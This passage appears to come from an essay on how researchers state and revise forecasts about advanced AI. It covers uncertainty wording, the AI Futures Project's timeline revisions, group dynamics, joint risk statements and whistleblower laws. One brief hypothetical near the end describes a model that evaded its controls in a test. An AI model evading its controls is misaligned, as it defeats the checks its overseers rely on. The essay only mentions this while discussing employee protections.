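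People can't always trace their views this well. Lifland's median date for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in the first half of 2024. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he writes that he has forgotten why, but thinks it was partly because he spent a lot of time with people who had shorter timelines. Another of Clarke's readers warned that technical arguments can hide deference, since a listener may think the arguments persuaded her when in fact she trusted the speaker.

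Leaving out the probability also makes a forecast hard to score. Anthropic has predicted very powerful AI by early 2027, sometimes with the words "we expect". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of the company's statements sound like a probability above 50% and others don't. If the prediction fails, a forecaster who meant 51% gets a Brier score of 0.26 and one who meant 90% gets 0.81, so nobody can say how badly Anthropic did. The post puts the probability at about 6% and credits the company for making a prediction at all.

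### Do audiences punish uncertainty?

A forecaster may worry that saying "15%" will make her sound uninformed. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested this in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports game, and then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between advisers, they were more likely to pick one who gave uncertain advice than one who claimed certainty.

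A forecaster would do better to say "I'm confident that the chance is around 15%" than "I'm really not sure, maybe 15%". The confident wording is honest only if she has thought about the question enough to stand by the number.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, using figures on topics such as unemployment and migration. People noticed when a figure came with a statement of uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came from verbal statements, such as a warning that the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges had little effect on trust.

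These results are encouraging, but they concern unemployment, which statisticians can measure, and sports, where the score is known the same evening. Neither audience had to wait years to learn whether an outlandish-sounding forecast was right. The participants were also mostly members of the public, whereas an AI researcher may care more about what a few dozen colleagues think.

A calm tone may also make forecasts of catastrophe sound insincere. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote in November 2026 that there was perhaps a 20% chance that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year, because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, complained that such warnings were buried in dry qualifiers. In Wennerberg's view, someone who really expected this would be beside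 themselves, and nobody doubts the sincerity of protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates.

This is one writer's reaction, and Gaertig and Simmons did not ask whether people believed that an adviser meant what they said. Both findings could be true, since an audience might consider a forecaster competent and still suspect that she doesn't feel what she is saying. She could put the number and its consequences in the first sentence and the qualifications after it without being any less accurate. Sounding more frightened than she is would also be a misstatement.

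### Changing a forecast in public

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project revise their forecasts often and publicly. The table gives its two best-known members' median forecast dates for AI that can match or beat leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | *AI 2027* published |
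| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and a new model |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Rapid progress in coding |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Better methods and data |
| November 2026 | Roughly even odds before 2028 | Roughly even odds before 2028 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The last row is approximate, because the group gave a range of 35% to 65% for its members.

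Newspapers treated the first change as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint from the *Guardian*, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The AI Futures Project objected that several articles had implied it was once confident about 2027. Some had also compared its old most likely year with a new median, or mistaken output based on Lifland's assumptions for Kokotajlo's view. Comparing the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's 2035 suggests a retreat of eight years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

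The group accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new most likely year. It changed its website to show Kokotajlo's assumptions first and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* had predicted a backlash of this kind and advised forecasters to state that prediction in writing, more prominently than in a footnote.

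By April the forecasts were moving the other way, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" A regular schedule probably makes revisions easier to publish, because a revision that readers expect every few months looks less like an admission of error. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had also publicly graded the group's scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. They also published the results of other ways of averaging the same predictions, which ranged from 58% to 84%.

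In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected one in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November, and they published their guesses about why the model had failed.

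The new forecast relies heavily on one report. METR's central estimate of the speed-up was 1.9, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the factor of 1.7. But METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.08. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the public version of the report also left out the specific evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. Outsiders who adopt the new dates are therefore deferring to the AI Futures Project, which is partly deferring to METR.

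That article's headline says that a former OpenAI researcher has "changed his story", although its text explains that the 80% was a guess. So within a year, headlines had made Kokotajlo sound as if he was backing down both when his dates got later and when they got earlier. Commentators who follow the subject closely had a different complaint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thought the November revisions went in the right direction but should have come months before, and that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These reactions don't show what most readers thought, and it would take a survey to find out whether the revisions had reduced their trust in the group.

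There is a fairer test than counting revisions. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 how much movement to expect from a forecaster who responds correctly to evidence. If she starts at a probability of *p*, the squares of all her changes until the question settles should add up, on average, to

*p*(1 − *p*).

For a forecast that starts at 20%, the expected total of the squared changes is 0.16. If a forecaster instead moves ten points up or down every month for three years, her total will be at least 0.36, which suggests that she is reacting to noise or to her audience. Bad luck could explain one high total but not a consistent pattern across many questions. Predictable changes are a different fault, close to the one Mowshowitz alleges. Readers can apply the test only to the probability of an event by a fixed date, so forecasters who publish a median should also publish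 such a probability.

It also helps to state how far off a forecast was. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* links to its author's earlier prediction that AI would manage tasks about four times longer when the results were easy to check than on METR's standard tests. The post reports that the true figure seemed to be about 20 times.

### Grace's remedies

Speakers control how they word and revise their forecasts, but how easy a forecast is to state also depends heavily on the other people present. Grace ended her reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky with a list of remedies she thought might work. Researchers have tested some of the ideas behind these remedies, but none of the tests described here involved AI forecasts.

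Having somebody go first is the remedy with the clearest experimental support. Grace suspects that the first person to speak makes the most difference, because that person takes the embarrassment and the next one is not alone. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors agree on a wrong answer, and went along with the group about 37% of the time. With one ally who answered correctly, they made a quarter as many errors. Even an ally who was more wrong than the majority reduced the errors to 9%. So the first person to speak at a workshop may help others just by disagreeing, even if her own forecast is poor.

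Grace also asks people to respond to odd-sounding concerns with kindness and curiosity, because speakers can't know that a listener won't judge them until the listener shows it. Amy Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company found that members who felt safe taking risks in front of one another were more likely to discuss errors and ask for help. This correlation doesn't show how much a chair could achieve by responding kindly to one strange forecast.

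Her third suggestion is to start with pairs or small groups, because raising a worry with one person is much easier than raising it with a room. Suppose ten people share a worry, but each will mention it to the whole room only if they know somebody else agrees. In a general discussion, they will all stay silent. If the chair first splits them into pairs, and each person has only a 10% chance of mentioning the worry to their partner, there is about a 65% chance that at least one pair will discover that they agree and can then speak up together.

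Discussion in small groups may also improve accuracy. In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues had 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires answer factual questions alone and then agree on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The researchers could check this because the questions had known answers, which forecasts about AI lack. A famous colleague could also dominate a group of five as easily as a larger one, so the chair should collect everyone's forecasts in writing before anybody talks.

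People who are worried about advanced AI can point to citable evidence instead of only their own fear. Grace compares such evidence to a fire alarm, which makes it reasonable to get up and look around even if nobody believes there is a fire. Her example was a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In the closest test of this idea, the 11-country climate study, telling people how many others agreed with them had little effect on their willingness to speak.

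Finally, she suggests that people decide in advance what would prompt them to act. Someone who has written "if AI does a bookkeeper's job for a month, I will raise this with the board" will at least notice if they later find an excuse not to. A 2006 review by the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran covered 94 tests of such if-then plans and found a medium-to-large effect on whether people achieved their goals, but these were mostly personal goals such as exercising or taking medicine.

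An organisation can also set triggers for action, and Grace thinks they should come from people who won't be present when the triggers are met. If a university official writes a fire policy months ahead, neither the official nor the students who follow it look frightened when the alarm rings. She imagines an AI company giving someone similar authority to tell a team to stop work on a project. The hard part would be choosing a measurement that people will still accept when the result is inconvenient.

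### What a joint statement gains and hides

A joint statement lets many people voice a concern together, so that nobody has to go first alone. The best-known example is the statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released in May 2023. Its organisers wrote in a short preface that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks from advanced AI. They hoped to overcome this obstacle and to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. The 22-word statement calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

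The organisers collected names privately and published more than 350 together, so nobody had to sign publicly before others did. They also kept the text short, which gave people less to disagree with. Adding a date, a probability or a policy would have lost some signers each time. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 benefited from the same approach.

But signatures are harder to interpret when many people share the blame. In the earlier model, a forecaster who signs alongside 349 others needs to think the outcome only about 1% likely for signing to be worth the risk. From her signature, a reader can infer only that she puts the probability above about 1%, or that she had some other reason to sign.

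People give very different estimates elsewhere. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, who signed the statement, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, while the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%. People with either estimate, or one of 2%, could fully accept the statement. They would probably disagree about what to do next, since a 2% risk might justify careful testing while near-certain extinction would justify stopping altogether.

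Organisers could recover much of this information by asking signers to estimate anonymously how likely the outcome is by a stated date, then publishing the spread of answers beside the names. Readers would then learn that 350 people signed and, for example, that half of them thought the risk was below 5%. Some signers might dislike showing their disagreement, because a single shared sentence makes them look more united.

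### Protection for employees

None of this helps much if an employer can punish the speaker. Kokotajlo has held back both by choice and because of his job. He wrote when launching *AI 2027* that in 2021 he had meant to publish predictions all the way to AGI but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. OpenAI later hired him, and he had limited freedom to speculate in public while he worked there, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The promised sequel appeared only after he left.

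In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The signers asked companies to stop using such agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

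The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly addresses this. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger doesn't involve breaking any law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

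The protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may fall outside it. It applies only to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. One of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been in contact with METR.

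US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. Existing federal protections mostly covered reports of violations in particular industries. As introduced, the bill would protect AI workers who tell regulators, Congress or their managers about violations of federal law, security lapses that could let foreigners obtain the technology, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger".

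The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The directive also protects people who report breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. It protects some people who go to the press, for instance when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

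Suppose the workshop forecaster takes a job at one of these companies and posts on her own account that she gives a 20% chance of AI doing any remote office job by the end of 2029. Probably none of these laws would protect her, because she hasn't reported a breach or a specific danger that her employer is creating, and she has told the public instead of an official. The US constitution's guarantee of free speech restrains the government, not private companies. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which might protect her if she campaigned for a pause in AI development but probably wouldn't cover a forecast alone.

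A colleague who works on safety would be in a much stronger position if he told the attorney general that a model had evaded its controls in a test and that managers planned to release it anyway. He would also be predicting harm, but from specific facts an official could investigate. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade falls between the two. It concerns a catastrophe, but a company's lawyers could argue that it describes the whole industry's future rather than a specific danger from one employer. Lawmakers have some reason to require a specific danger, because if the law protected every prediction of disaster, a company would struggle to dismiss a bad employee who had once made one.

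Companies can fill this gap more easily than legislatures. The signers of the 2024 letter asked for freedom to raise risk-related concerns in public as long as staff protected trade secrets, and a company could say explicitly that this includes personal forecasts. But a forecast can itself give away a secret. If a senior researcher's forecast jumps from 10% to 60% overnight, competitors and investors will guess that she has seen a striking result. A company could reduce that problem by collecting employees' forecasts anonymously and publishing the spread every three months, which would also spare employees from having to speak alone.
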